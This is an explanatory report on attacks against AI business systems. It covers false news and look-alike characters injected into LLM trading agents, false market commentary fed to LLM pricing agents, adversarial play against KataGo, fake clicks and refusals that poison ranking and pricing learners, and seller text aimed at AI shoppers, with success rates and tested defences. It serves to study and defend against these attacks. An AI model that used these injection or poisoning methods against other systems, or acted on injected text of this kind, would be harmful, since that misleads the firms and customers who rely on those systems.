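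The average loss is suspiciously large. The system earned 7.9% over the 14 months without news and 19.2% with it, so all the headlines about all ten companies added about 11 percentage points. Yet hiding one company's headlines for a single day lowered the return by a third of that. This is probably because one different trade changes how much money is available for the next, and so alters every later trade. If the unattacked run happened to be lucky, almost any disturbance would lower its return. Rizvani and colleagues report no comparison with harmless changes, so it isn't clear how much of the loss came from the attack itself.

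Their tests on other language models are easier to interpret. OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, often recognised the foreign letters, and its accuracy at matching headlines to companies fell by only 8 points. The drop was 45 points for GPT-5 and about 80 for FinGPT and FinLLaMA, two other models specialised in finance. FinLLaMA had the highest return on unaltered news, 19.5% against 16.8% for o3, so a firm that chose its model by past returns would have picked one of the most vulnerable.

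An ordinary rival can't replace letters in another outlet's headlines with look-alike characters, but it could hide text in its own announcements. Both edits leave traces that software can look for. A simple program stopped the look-alike attack every time by restoring the original letters, although it would need new rules for other look-alike characters.

### False reports posted to an agent

An ordinary sentence leaves no such trace. Wang and Saxena tested what an attacker could do with only a public account and no knowledge of the agent. Their main agent was about 130 lines of code around a single call to GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model. For each of 15 US stocks, it received daily prices, *technical indicators* (figures calculated from past prices), its current holdings, available cash and some news. Its instructions were to follow price trends, and it answered with an action (buy, sell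 or hold) and a number of shares.

The researchers added text to the news and counted an attack as a success if the action or the number of shares changed. In 150 repeated runs without added text, neither changed, so random variation in the model's answers doesn't explain the results.

The tests covered about 10,000 decisions in total. In the main comparison, false information changed 62% of decisions and injected instructions changed 14%. The second figure rises to 16% without the injected instructions that tried to misuse tools this agent did not have. The gap makes sense because an injected instruction has to override the agent's trading rules, while a false report only has to give the agent wrong information to apply them to.

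Reports that made a single concrete claim worked best, succeeding 79% of the time, compared with 51% for vague reports of a change in market mood. Two short reports, one of an executive's arrest and one of an accounting scandal, changed the decision for all 15 stocks in all ten repetitions, though nobody had tuned them to the model. Reports about one company affected trades in another only 7% of the time. The agent evidently checked which company a report named but could not verify the report.

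Wording that made a report look credible strongly affected its success. When the researchers removed the named source or the signs of urgency from the arrest report, its success rate fell from 100% to 0%, though the claim stayed the same. Phrases that expressed doubt cut success by 60% to 80%. This evidence is thin, since the researchers tested each report on only one stock, with five repetitions. Lu and Zhang, whose work Wang and Saxena discuss, found that the claimed publisher made no difference to language models that forecast events. If the effect is real, defenders would struggle to filter out such wording without also hiding real events from the agent, because genuine breaking news also names sources and sounds urgent.

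For three of the stocks, Wang and Saxena mixed a false report with up to 240 other headlines, and it still changed every decision. In a system that averages scores, the same report would have had almost no effect. But the extra headlines were general market commentary, and none contradicted the false claim, as a company's denial would in a real market.

### How the agent's position changes the result

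The effect of an attack also depended on what the agent was about to do. False technical indicators changed 91% of planned holds but only 12% of planned purchases. An agent planning to hold has little evidence against a new signal, while one planning to buy already has real indicators that support the purchase. Concrete false claims succeeded against 69% of planned holds and 100% of planned purchases.

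In the test, no attacks succeeded when the agent already owned the stock. The agent was going to sell anyway, so a false report that made the company look bad could not change its decision. The result therefore doesn't show that such an agent is safe.

The owner's settings also affected how often attacks succeeded. In a test on five stocks, the success rate was 70% when the agent had instructions to trade aggressively and 28% when it had instructions to be cautious. The cautious instructions stopped every attack on the three stocks the agent would have left alone, but none on the two it was going to buy.

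Counting any change in the model's action as a success might exaggerate the attacker's control. In separate tests based on 22 kinds of market event, the new action was the one the attacker intended in 87% of successful attacks. For vague stories about market mood, the figure was 52%. A rival that wants a particular trade therefore has to invent a specific event, which somebody can check.

### Larger models and teams of agents

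Wang and Saxena repeated five of their strongest attacks on two larger OpenAI models, using five stocks.

| Model | Concrete false claim | Market mood | False indicators | Several false sources | All five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 53% | 20% | 53% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 33% | 0% | 0% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 43% | 40% | 60% | 40% | 45% |

GPT-4o resisted false indicators, probably because they contradicted the real ones in the same prompt, but it had nothing to check a report of an arrest against. GPT-5 ignored that report for the two stocks it would not otherwise have traded, but not for the other three. GPT-5 was more than a year old when the study appeared, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

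In most of these tests, the added text was labelled as adversarial, which should have made the attack harder. In a test of four models from three companies, the researchers removed the label and put the text first among the ordinary headlines. The attack's success rate rose from 0% to 46% against Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 34% to 60% against GPT-4o-mini, and from 67% to 72% against Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. It stayed at 70% against GPT-4.1-mini. A firm that tested Claude only with labelled text would have thought it immune. These tests used the 12 reports that had worked best on GPT-4o-mini, so weaker reports would presumably succeed less often.

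Some trading systems divide the work among several agents. Wang and Saxena compared three such designs with a single agent on eight stocks.

| Arrangement | How it reaches a decision | All attacks | Concrete false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One model reads everything and trades | 75% | 100% |
| Chain | A news analyst reports to a risk reviewer, who reports to a trader | 28% | 12% |
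| Hierarchy | Three analysts report to an agent that combines their views for a trader | 9% | 12% |
| Peer debate | Three analysts exchange views for two rounds, then a trader reads the debate | 74% | 100% |

In the hierarchy, the combining agent compared the false story with the other analysts' views and the real indicators, then sent the trader a cautious summary. In the debate, the analysts repeated the story to one another until they seemed to agree on it. At least one analyst or reviewer included the story in their output in every run of all three designs, so the hierarchy's advantage came from how the trader reacted.

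A design that rarely trades would also score well on this test. Without an attack, the hierarchy traded as often as the single agent, but on only one stock in eight, which is too few to rule out this explanation. The researchers did not test whether the hierarchy would still act on a true report of an arrest, so it might ignore true and false reports alike.

### What misled agents lose

An attacker can use false news to change a model's trades, but whether those trades make money depends on the market. Wang and Saxena tested their single agent on two months of past prices for six stocks, starting with $10,000 in cash and $10,000 of credit. One false report made little difference to the final balance. When they repeated false good news throughout the period, the agent ended with $1,309 more on average than it did without the attack, mostly because one stock soared. Repeated false bad news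 left it with $309 less.

A rival that only wants to hurt a competitor therefore can't be sure that false news will do so. To profit, the rival would have to trade before the orders that the news triggers, which takes money and a brokerage account. Each false report steered about $16,000 of trades, which is trivial in a large market unless many agents read the same post and react the same way. Nobody knows how many would, and the simulation did not let the agent's orders move prices.

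*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) found a clearer loss, though in only one month of simulated trading. Its agents started with $5,000, chose among about 100 Nasdaq shares and paid no trading costs. One agent, which could decide what to look up and when, earned 7.8% without news and 11.6% with real news. When coordinated false stories replaced the news about selected companies, it earned 5.3%, less than with no news at all. Even real news increased its risk, raising the largest share of its money in any one stock from 39% to 80%.

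A second agent, which followed fixed steps, earned 5.8% with false news. Yan and colleagues describe this as close to its normal result, but elsewhere they give its normal return as about 1%, so by their figures the false news did not lower its return. They caused far more damage by corrupting an agent's record of its own holdings, which in one case led to a 61% loss. That attack requires access to the owner's system.

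### Whether the news is worth reading

A firm can end the threat by not letting its agent read news, but it would lose any profit the news brought in. The evidence on that profit conflicts. Rizvani's system and Yan's first agent both earned more with real news, but Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, found no such benefit in a more careful test.

The test used past prices of 56 large US companies from 2020, 2022 and 2026, and the agents saw each headline only after it was published. Wang ran two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash, with and without headlines in 18 matched pairs of runs. Removing the headlines changed the return by −0.3 percentage points on average, with a 95% interval from −3.4 to +2.7. Giving the agents headlines about the wrong companies did no measurable harm either.

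In Wang's wider set of runs, all five models that traded regularly were more likely to buy stocks with good news, but good news hardly predicted the following week's return. Prices had mostly adjusted by the time the models could trade. A test that ignores publication times can hide this adjustment. When Wang matched headlines to prices by date, a simple rule that traded on company results and forecasts could act on evening news at that afternoon's price, and it earned 0.32% per trade. With the correct publication times, it lost 0.07% per trade.

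That error probably doesn't explain the gain in Rizvani's study, where trades took place the next morning, but chance might. Rizvani and colleagues compared a single run with news to a single run without it, and in Wang's tests, two runs that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 points apart on average.

Headlines add no measurable return for an agent that trades large US companies once a week, and a rival can manipulate them. Removing them therefore looks sensible, though the worst five-day loss was 0.8 points larger without them. In a smaller test with nine stocks and index funds, removing headlines lowered returns by 9.5 points, but the interval was very wide and included zero.

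The case for keeping the news is stronger for funds that trade small companies or trade very quickly. Lopez-Lira and Tang found that GPT-4's scores of headlines predicted later price movements, especially for smaller companies and after bad news, according to *Large Language Model-Driven Small-Capitalization Trading*. Wang found that share prices of large companies moved by 0.4% in the first hour after news about results or forecasts. An agent would have to trade within that hour to catch any of that move, which would leave little time to wait for a second source or a denial.

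## Pricing systems that respond to a rival's signals

A shop's best price depends on its competitors' prices, so it can hardly ignore them, whereas a fund can stop its trading agent from reading the news. A rival can therefore influence a pricing system with real prices as well as false ones.

### Influence through real prices

A *Q-learning* program learns by trial and error which prices bring the most profit. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) paired one with a pricing agent based on a language model. Two language-model agents readily kept prices high together, but the language-model agent switched to defensive pricing against the Q-learning program, and repeated cuts drove prices down. Prices had not settled after 1,000 rounds.

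A rival can also profit from such reactions. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found that language-model agents in some set-ups earn more by regularly undercutting programs that learn slowly. Such undercutting is ordinary competition. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) cites a similar warning from Fish and colleagues that competitors may be able to exploit Q-learning programs.

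A firm could stop rivals from using their prices to influence its pricing system by ignoring those prices, but it might then earn less. In the study by Bichler and colleagues, pricing agents played against copies of themselves. Agents that were given raw market histories, including rivals' prices, could keep prices above the competitive level. When agents were given only summaries of their own past profits, their prices moved towards that level. The two kinds of agent also set prices in different ways, so access to rivals' prices may not explain the whole difference.

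### A market with two firms

To study false signals, Lee and Park (2026), in *Market Signal Injection*, used a standard model of price competition. In each round, all firms choose their prices at the same time, and customers then decide where to buy. The share of potential customers who buy from firm $i$ is

$$q_i=\frac{e^{(a_i-p_i)/\mu}}{1+\sum_j e^{(a_j-p_j)/\mu}} .$$

Here $p_i$ is the firm's price and $a_i$ is the quality of its product. Customers switch to a cheaper seller more readily when $\mu$ is smaller. The 1 in the denominator represents customers who buy nothing. Every firm's product has a quality of 2, every firm pays $c=\$1$ per unit, and $\mu$ is 0.25. A firm's profit per potential customer is $(p_i-c)\,q_i$.

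The competitive benchmark is the price at which neither firm can gain by changing its own price alone. It satisfies

$$p=c+\frac{\mu}{1-q},$$

which gives $1.47 with two firms. Each firm then sells to 47% of potential customers and earns 22.3 cents per potential customer. The joint-profit benchmark is the price that two cooperating firms would choose:

$$p=c+\frac{\mu}{1-2q}.$$

This gives a price of $1.92 and a profit of 33.7 cents each. The joint price is higher because a firm that cuts its price alone takes customers from its rival, while firms that cut together attract only people who would otherwise have bought nothing.

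The first formula also implies that a firm's most profitable price in any one round is above $c+\mu=\$1.25$, however little its rival charges, because $q$ is always above zero.

Lee and Park summarise each market by comparing the firms' average profit $\bar\pi$ with the two benchmarks:

$$\Delta=\frac{\bar\pi-22.3}{33.7-22.3}.$$

A $\Delta$ of 0 means the firms earn competitive profits, and a $\Delta$ of 1 means they earn the maximum joint profit. At about −1.95 they earn nothing on average, and below that they lose money.

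### Changing how market data reads

In these simulated markets, a language model sets each firm's price. Its prompt asks it to maximise long-run profit and gives it the cost, the demand formula, the prices of the last five rounds and its own profits. The attacker is a competing firm that can edit the market information in the target's prompt, but not the target's standing instructions or the model's weights. It never tells the model what to charge. Lee and Park tested three kinds of edit:

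- *Number format*: the rival's price appears as "147 cents", in words, with extra decimals or in one of four other forms.
- *Order*: the firms' prices appear in a different order.
- *Commentary*: the prompt includes one of six sentences about the market, such as "Market conditions are stagnating with weakening demand."

The demand formula stayed the same throughout, so the sentence about weakening demand was false. Each run lasted 300 rounds, and $\Delta$ covers the last 50. The researchers ran nearly every condition five times. They tested nine open-weight models in two-firm and three-firm markets, and three proprietary models in two-firm markets only.

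The sentence about stagnation caused the most consistent damage. The table shows its effect when there are two firms. The profits, in cents per potential customer, are calculated from $\Delta$ and the benchmarks.

| Model | Δ, no attack | Δ, attack | Average profit, no attack | Average profit, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | −1.75 | −2.47 | 2 | −6 |
| Qwen-14B | −0.53 | −1.92 | 16 | 0 |
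| Qwen-32B | −1.45 | −1.90 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen-72B | −1.60 | −1.94 | 4 | 0 |
| Llama-8B | −1.19 | −3.95 | 9 | −23 |
| Llama-70B | +0.05 | −1.83 | 23 | 1 |
| Mistral-7B | −1.08 | −3.78 | 10 | −21 |
| Gemma-9B | −0.15 | −3.84 | 21 | −22 |
| Gemma-27B | −1.85 | −1.89 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | +0.59 | −1.95 | 29 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | +0.61 | −1.88 | 29 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.72 | −0.41 | 31 | 18 |

Gemma-9B's average profit of 21 cents became a loss of 22 cents, even though the prompt stated the product's cost. Two firms would lose that much if both charged about 57 cents for a product that cost them $1. GPT-4o's profits almost disappeared.

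Qwen-72B and Gemma-27B earned almost nothing without an attack, so the small effects on them don't show that they are robust. Among the models that did well on clean data, Claude Haiku 4.5 held up best, but it still lost more than 40% of its profit.

Any added text might affect a language model, so Lee and Park also tested three neutral sentences in the same place, under the same label, on Llama-8B, Qwen-7B and Gemma-9B. The pessimistic sentence produced a statistically significant change in all three models, while no neutral sentence did so in any of them. Compared with the neutral text, the pessimistic sentence lowered $\Delta$ by 3.14 for Llama-8B, 1.12 for Qwen-7B and 4.31 for Gemma-9B. The meaning of the sentence therefore mattered, although the neutral sentences taken together also lowered Llama-8B's $\Delta$ by 0.74.

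The evidence on number format is weaker. Writing the rival's price in words seemed to raise Llama-8B's $\Delta$ from −1.19 to +0.85, but the same model scored +0.79 with no attack in the separate runs for the neutral-text test. Differences between batches of runs can be about as large as the apparent effect of the format. The evidence that the pessimistic sentence does damage is stronger, because the damage appeared again in the later runs.

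Some sentences that seemed likely to raise prices also sharply reduced profits. When the commentary reported a shift towards premium pricing, Gemma-9B's $\Delta$ fell to −1.89 and barely varied between runs. Two firms would get this result if both charged $3.50, the simulation's maximum price, at which almost nobody buys. A sentence about rising costs had the same effect. The attack probably pushed prices far too high in these cases, but $\Delta$ measures only profit and cannot confirm this.

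### How one firm's error spreads

The attacker edited only one firm's data, but competitors' prices moved too. With either the sentence about stagnation or one about aggressive price cuts, the other firm's average price moved 83% to 99% as much as the target's in the two-firm market. In the three-firm market, the figure was 65% to 99%.

The other firm received accurate data, and the target's price was a real offer. In this market, a profit-maximising firm should respond to a rival's small price cut of 10 cents by cutting its own price by about 4 cents. The language models followed their rival's price much more closely, and some apparently followed it below cost. If one firm charges 57 cents, the other maximises its profit by charging $1.27, at which it sells to the 6% of customers who still prefer its product and earns 1.5 cents per potential customer.

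A false signal can therefore harm a firm that never received it. That firm could check every input for tampering and find nothing wrong.

### Whether the attacker gains

This spread also weakens the motive for the attack, because the attacker in the two-firm market is the other firm. $\Delta$ averages the two firms' profits, and Lee and Park do not report them separately. But when the average is a loss of 22 cents and both firms' prices have fallen by similar amounts, the attacker has almost certainly lost money too.

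A smarter attacker would choose its own prices rather than leave them to a model that copies the target. The demand formula gives the best result the attacker could get if the target's price stayed fixed.

| Target's price | Attacker's best price | Attacker's profit (cents) | Target's profit (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.57 | $1.27 | 1.5 | −40 |
| $1.47 | $1.47 | 22 | 22 |
| $1.92 | $1.66 | 41 | 20 |
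| $3.50 | $1.80 | 55 | 0.2 |

An attacker that talks the target's price down to 57 cents loses most of its own profit, even if it sets its own price optimally in response. It would do better to talk the target's price up. Pushing it to $3.50 would earn the attacker the most, but the target would then have hardly any sales and would probably lower its price soon. A push to $1.92 might last longer because it would cost the target only about 2 cents, and it would still nearly double the attacker's profit. Lee and Park did not test an attacker that chose its own prices this way, and their results give little evidence that commentary can steer a model to a chosen price.

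The pessimistic sentence can benefit customers, at least for a while. Lee and Park's appendix shows that *consumer surplus*, the value customers receive beyond what they pay, rises whenever prices fall and demand stays the same. They give the formula but no measured results. By that formula, surplus per potential customer would rise from about 72 cents at the competitive price to $1.60 if both firms charged 57 cents. A rival with large reserves might accept losses to drive the target out of business and raise prices later, but firms cannot leave the market in this simulation.

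Lee and Park do not show that anyone uses this attack in a real market. A rival would need access to the target's data, perhaps through a company that formats price data or supplies commentary. The study also tested no models released after Claude Haiku 4.5, which came out in October 2025. A report that demand is weakening may also be true, so a model that ignored all such reports would make different mistakes.

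### Removing commentary and limiting prices

Lee and Park tested two defences. The first cleans the market data before the model reads it by deleting any line labelled "Market signal:", removing dollar signs and some annotations, and converting cents to dollars. The second adds limits to the target's instructions and then enforces them on its answer. The price must be at least the unit cost, between $1.00 and $2.50, and within 15% of the previous price.

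The table gives $\Delta$ for the sentence about stagnation.

| Model | No attack | Attack, no defence | Attack, commentary removed | Attack, price limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | −1.75 | −2.47 | −1.41 | −1.85 |
| Llama-8B | −1.19 | −3.95 | −0.21 | −1.70 |
| Mistral-7B | −1.08 | −3.78 | −1.45 | −1.74 |
| Gemma-9B | −0.15 | −3.84 | +0.36 | −1.89 |
| GPT-4o-mini | +0.59 | −1.95 | +0.61 | −1.52 |
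| GPT-4o | +0.61 | −1.88 | +0.08 | −1.60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.72 | −0.41 | +0.59 | −1.09 |

Removing the commentary worked well because it deleted the attack. GPT-4o did not fully recover, but with five runs per condition the gap could be due to chance. The filter matches a fixed label, so it would miss the same sentence under a different label. It also does nothing about prices written in words or changes of order, and it would delete true reports along with false ones.

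The price limits stopped the heavy losses but left most firms with almost no profit. The 15% rule only slows falling prices, which can still drop from $1.50 to $1.00 in three rounds. The lower limit is also too low for this market, where the best price is never below $1.25. A real firm would have to estimate that figure. With Claude Haiku 4.5, profits were lower under the limits than without them.

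Limits can also change prices when nobody attacks. In separate runs without an attack, limits raised Qwen-7B's $\Delta$ from −1.52 to +0.84 and Gemma-9B's from +0.43 to +0.90. The firms benefited, but both results were close to the joint-profit benchmark, where customers normally pay more.

Lee and Park also wrote three sentences meant to undermine the limits, such as a claim that the usual price estimates were out of date. None reduced profits more than the original sentence did against the same defence. But three handwritten sentences are a weak test, because a determined attacker could try thousands.

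### An opponent's moves in Go

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) reports a controlled test of what a rival can do with legitimate moves alone. The researchers attacked KataGo, an open-source program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. Their attacking program could only place stones or pass, like any other player. It trained by playing many games against a fixed copy of KataGo. It could query KataGo's network for an evaluation of any position but had no access to the network's weights.

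The winning strategy got KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones and then captured the group. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often did not reflect the danger until one move before the capture. The attacker won 97% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, and 72% when it examined ten million. The attacker was nonetheless a weak player that lost to human amateurs. Training it took 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

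The strategy also worked against programs that the attacker had not trained against, but less often, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. A Go expert on the research team learned the strategy from game records and, without help from a computer, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games.

KataGo's developers began adding ring-shaped positions to its training games in December 2022, and the original attacker soon lost almost every game. But after more training, the attacker found a new version of the same trick. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested stronger defences and beat each of them with newly trained attackers.

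| Version attacked | Defence | Positions examined per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Training on ring-shaped positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | More of the same training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Training that also included newer attacks | 65,536 | 56% |
| Researchers' version | Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 65,536 | 42% |
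| Researchers' new program | A different network design, the vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds of retraining, one new attacker won 81% of games when the program examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one known attack took few resources, but each defence failed against variations that a human player would handle easily.

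A rival could attack a pricing system in the same way, by training a program to find sequences of real prices that provoke costly replies. The rival would need a copy of the system to practise on, which is possible if the target uses software that anyone can buy or download. The rival might not gain from the target's losses, whereas in Go one player's loss is always the other's win.

It is unclear whether these attacks still work on current versions of KataGo. The KataGo project's website lists stronger networks from March and April 2026. *Transformers are here*, an announcement by the Go analysis service AI Sensei, describes a newer transformer-based network that makes fewer mistakes in complicated fights. Neither source reports a test against ring-shaped attacks. Better play is weak evidence of resistance to them, because KataGo was already far better than any human when the first attacker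 beat it.

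## Fake clicks, reviews and web pages that shape what models learn

KataGo's developers changed how it plays by adding new positions to its training games. Many business prediction models also keep training, mostly on their users' behavior, and a rival can be one of those users.

### How user behaviour becomes training data

An online shop uses a model to rank the coffees it sells. Customers look mainly at the top few and buy some of them. The shop records what they did, updates the model, and shows the next customers a new ranking. Recommendation systems work in much the same way.

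Demand forecasts can feed back on themselves too. A forecast that is too low leaves the coffee retailer short of stock, and the low sales it then records can lower its next forecast.

Such loops can distort a model even without an attacker. Ginart, Zhang and Kwon (2021), in *Competing AI*, simulated predictors that competed for users. Each user tended to pick a predictor that was right about them, and only that predictor received the user's data. When four neural networks competed to recognise five hand postures, each became good at one or two postures and poor at the others. A company that loses a group of customers to a rival may also lose the data it needs to win them back.

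A rival can influence what a shop's models learn by adding fake actions, such as clicks, that promote its own product or demote someone else's. A fake click stays in the shop's records and affects every later model trained on them until the shop deletes it or enough genuine clicks outweigh it. If the rival instead shows a false price to a forecasting model that has already been trained, the error can end when the true price returns.

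### Two hundred views without a purchase

Suppose a shop ranks coffees by purchase rate. The leading product has had 1,000 views and 50 purchases, a rate of 5%. A competitor's product has had 1,000 views and 45 purchases, a rate of 4.5%. The competitor sends 200 fake visitors who look at the leading product and leave. Its estimated rate falls to

$$\frac{50}{1000+200}\approx 4.2\%,$$

and the two products swap places. In fact, 112 fake views would have been enough.

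The competitor could instead buy six units of its own product, which would raise its rate to 51 out of 1,006, or 5.1%. That also puts the product first, but only temporarily. Customers now see it more often and still buy it only 4.5% of the time, so its estimated rate drops below 5% after about 140 more views.

Undoing the effect of the fake views takes much longer. The demoted product needs about 800 honest views before its estimate returns to 4.5%, and it now gets fewer views each day. If the top position brings 1,000 views a day and the second position 100, the shop corrects for the fake purchases in a few hours and for the fake views in eight days.

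Review ratings can be just as slow to recover. Twenty fake one-star reviews lower the average of a product with 40 reviews from 4.5 stars to 3.3. If honest customers keep giving it 4.5 on average, it needs 640 more reviews to get back to 4.4.

With 1,000 views, random variation typically moves a 5% purchase rate by about 0.7 percentage points, so these two coffees could easily swap places even without an attack. Standard ranking algorithms allow for this variation, but that does not protect them from fake users.

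### Rankings that allow for fake users

In *Learning Product Rankings Robust to Fake Users*, Golrezaei, Manshadi and colleagues (2020) worked out how much damage fake users can do and how to limit it. In their model, each real customer looks at products from the top down, clicks on product $i$ with a fixed probability $\mu_i$, and stops after a click. A customer who doesn't click either leaves or moves on to the next product. Out of $T$ visitors, $F$ are fake. They can click or not as they choose, and the shop can't tell them from real customers.

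The researchers measure the damage by *regret*, the number of real clicks the shop loses compared with showing the best ranking from the start. Regret grows much more slowly than $T$ if the algorithm eventually finds the best ranking, but in proportion to $T$ if it settles on a bad one.

A common method, called *upper confidence bound* or UCB, gives each product a score of roughly

$$r_i+\sqrt{\frac{c\log T}{\eta_i}},$$

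where $r_i$ is its click rate so far, $\eta_i$ is the number of customers who have looked at it, and $c$ is a constant. The second term is large for products that few people have seen, so the method gives them a chance near the top. With honest users, this works very well.

Golrezaei and colleagues defeat it in an example with only two products. Every real customer who sees the first product clicks on it, half of those who see the second product click on it, and nobody looks below the top position. The fake users arrive early and at first click on nothing, which makes both products look bad. Then they click on the second product whenever it is on top, but never on the first. When they leave, the second product has the higher score and takes the top position. Real customers click on it often enough to keep it there, and since nobody sees the first product any more, its estimate never recovers.

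This takes about $4\log^2T$ fake users. For two million visitors, that is roughly 840 fake users, and the shop would lose almost a million clicks. The theorem describes how these totals grow but does not guarantee the exact figures. The fake users succeed mainly by withholding clicks from the better product, for the same reason that the fake views in the coffee example did lasting harm.

The researchers' first remedy, Fake-Aware Ranking, assumes that the shop knows an upper limit, $F$, on the number of fake users. Those users can distort a rate based on $\eta_i$ observations by at most $F/\eta_i$, so the algorithm adds that amount to the usual margin for chance. It decides that one product is better than another only when the lowest plausible rate for the first is above the highest plausible rate for the second. Until then, it gives priority to whichever product it has observed less.

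This caution means the shop needs many views to establish a small difference. If it allows for 200 fake users, 1,200 views leave a margin of $200/1200$, or about 17 percentage points, on each coffee's rate. To separate 5% from 4.5%, the shop would need about 80,000 views of each coffee, even before allowing for chance. Ranking two coffees in the wrong order does little harm when their rates are that close.

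A second algorithm, Fake-Oblivious Ranking with Cross-Learning, does not need to know $F$. It runs several learners side by side and randomly assigns each visitor to one. The first learner gets about half of the visitors, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on. Later learners get few fake users but learn slowly, so the algorithm lets them use some of the earlier learners' observations. It also passes the later learners' conclusions about which product is better to the earlier learners. If a later learner's conclusion contradicts an earlier learner's, the algorithm discards the earlier learner.

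Golrezaei and colleagues tested both algorithms in a simulation with ten products and two million visitors, about 20,000 of them fake. Most of the fake visitors came early and tried to push the sixth- and seventh-best products into the top four. UCB did best at first, but it settled on a ranking that included both promoted products and kept losing clicks. The new algorithms started slowly but eventually found the right ranking.

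The algorithm that was not given the number of fake users lost fewer clicks than the one that was. In one run, its first learner had ranked the two promoted products highest by visitor 50,000. By visitor 150,000, the fourth learner had correctly found that the best product beat the sixth-best. This contradicted the first learner's ranking, so the algorithm dropped the first learner.

Both guarantees assume that real customers' tastes stay fixed. In a real shop, a falling click rate may mean people have lost interest, and an algorithm that responds slowly to fake changes will also respond slowly to real ones.

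### Prices learned from false responses

A seller can also learn what to charge by watching who buys. *Toward Optimal Regret in Robust Pricing* (Kalupahana, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) studies a seller whose buyers are all willing to pay the same unknown amount. The seller offers a price to each buyer in turn and learns only whether that buyer accepts.

Suppose buyers would pay $10 for a bag of coffee, but the seller knows only that the figure is between $0 and $16. The seller tries $8 and makes a sale, tries $12 and does not, and keeps halving the range until it reaches $10. If the first visitor is a fake who refuses $8, the seller searches below $8. Real buyers accept all of these lower offers, so the price rises towards $8 and stays there. A single false refusal then costs the seller about $2 on every later bag.

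The researchers' algorithm avoids this by testing both ends of its current range before each halving. When a real buyer accepts $8, the seller learns that the range is too low and goes back a step. Once the range is tiny, the seller can stop after $C+1$ consistent tests if it knows that at most $C$ responses are false. If it doesn't know $C$, it keeps testing the upper end at random, but less and less often.

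Regret here means lost revenue. No deterministic method can keep it from growing in proportion to $C$. For example, buyers might all be willing to pay at most $5, or all at most $10. In the $10 case, a rival makes the first $C$ responses look as if the limit were $5, so the seller can't tell the two cases apart during those rounds. A price of $5 or less loses at least $5 per buyer in the $10 case, and a higher price loses $5 per buyer in the $5 case. The seller must therefore lose an average of at least $2.50 per false response in one of the two cases.

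Real sellers set prices from many features, such as the season and the type of customer. *Decoupling Corruption and Horizon in Robust Contextual Pricing* (Castiglioni and Stradi, 2026) extends the results to prices that depend on $d$ features. In the simplest version of the method, the seller divides its past observations into $2C+1$ groups, so that each false response can spoil only one group. Each group gives a lower limit for what the next customer would pay, and the seller charges the $(C+1)$th highest limit. With two false responses and five groups, the limits might be $13, $12, $9.60, $9.55 and $9.50. The seller charges the third highest, $9.60, and the two spoiled groups can't push the price above what the customer would pay.

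The table shows how regret grows in each problem, leaving out constants and assuming a fixed set of products for the ranking.

| What the firm learns | Limit on false data | Regret if the firm knows the limit | Regret if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| A product ranking | $F$ fake users | $F+\log T$ | $F\log T$ |
| One price | $C$ false responses | $C+\log T$ | $C+\log^2T$ |
| A price from $d$ features | $C$ false responses | $Cd+d^2\log T$ | $Cd+d^2\log T+d\log^2T$ |

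Protecting against false data costs a seller revenue even if no attack comes. With honest buyers, the best methods for one price have regret that grows only as $\log\log T$. For a million buyers, and with logarithms to base 2, $\log\log T$ is about 4, $\log T$ is about 20 and $\log^2T$ is about 400. Castiglioni and Stradi prove that a seller who doesn't know $C$ can't avoid the $\log^2T$ term if it wants a high-probability guarantee that losses from false data grow only in proportion to $C$.

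A rival posing as a customer can refuse a seller's offers for free, but it has to pay to fake a sale. Cheap attacks therefore lower the price the model learns, which usually hurts the rival too. The rival could gain more by pushing the price up, but it would have to keep buying at prices that real customers reject.

### Product text and AI shoppers

Shoppers increasingly ask an AI assistant what to buy, and the assistant reads text that sellers wrote. Editing a page to rank higher in the assistant's answers is called *generative engine optimisation*. It is evasion, as defined earlier, because the text is an input to a model that is already trained. But the page stays online and can affect every later answer. If the assistant's purchases go into a shop's records, they can also influence how the shop itself ranks products.

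Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how much money a single sentence in a product description is worth. They showed a model two equally good products at the same price, added a sentence to one description, and then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. They ran 113,472 trials on seven models and also tested Jev, a model that gives a probability for each option instead of writing text. The table shows the extra price that each sentence could offset for headphones.

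| Added claim | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Llama-3.3-70B | Jev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Best seller, over 10,000 customers | 12.9% | 1.8% | 13.4% | 2.0% |
| Top seller, over 100,000 customers | 21.4% | 8.0% | 15.1% | 15.4% |
| Recommended by experts | 19.8% | 1.6% | 14.0% | 1.5% |
| Almost out of stock | 1.6% | 0% | 0% | 0.3% |

With GPT-4o, the claim of 10,000 customers was worth about $17 on a $130 product. The meaning of the sentence mattered, since a neutral sentence was worth only 2%. An endorsement from audio experts was worth about 2% on a coffee machine, compared with 22% for one from experts in the right field.

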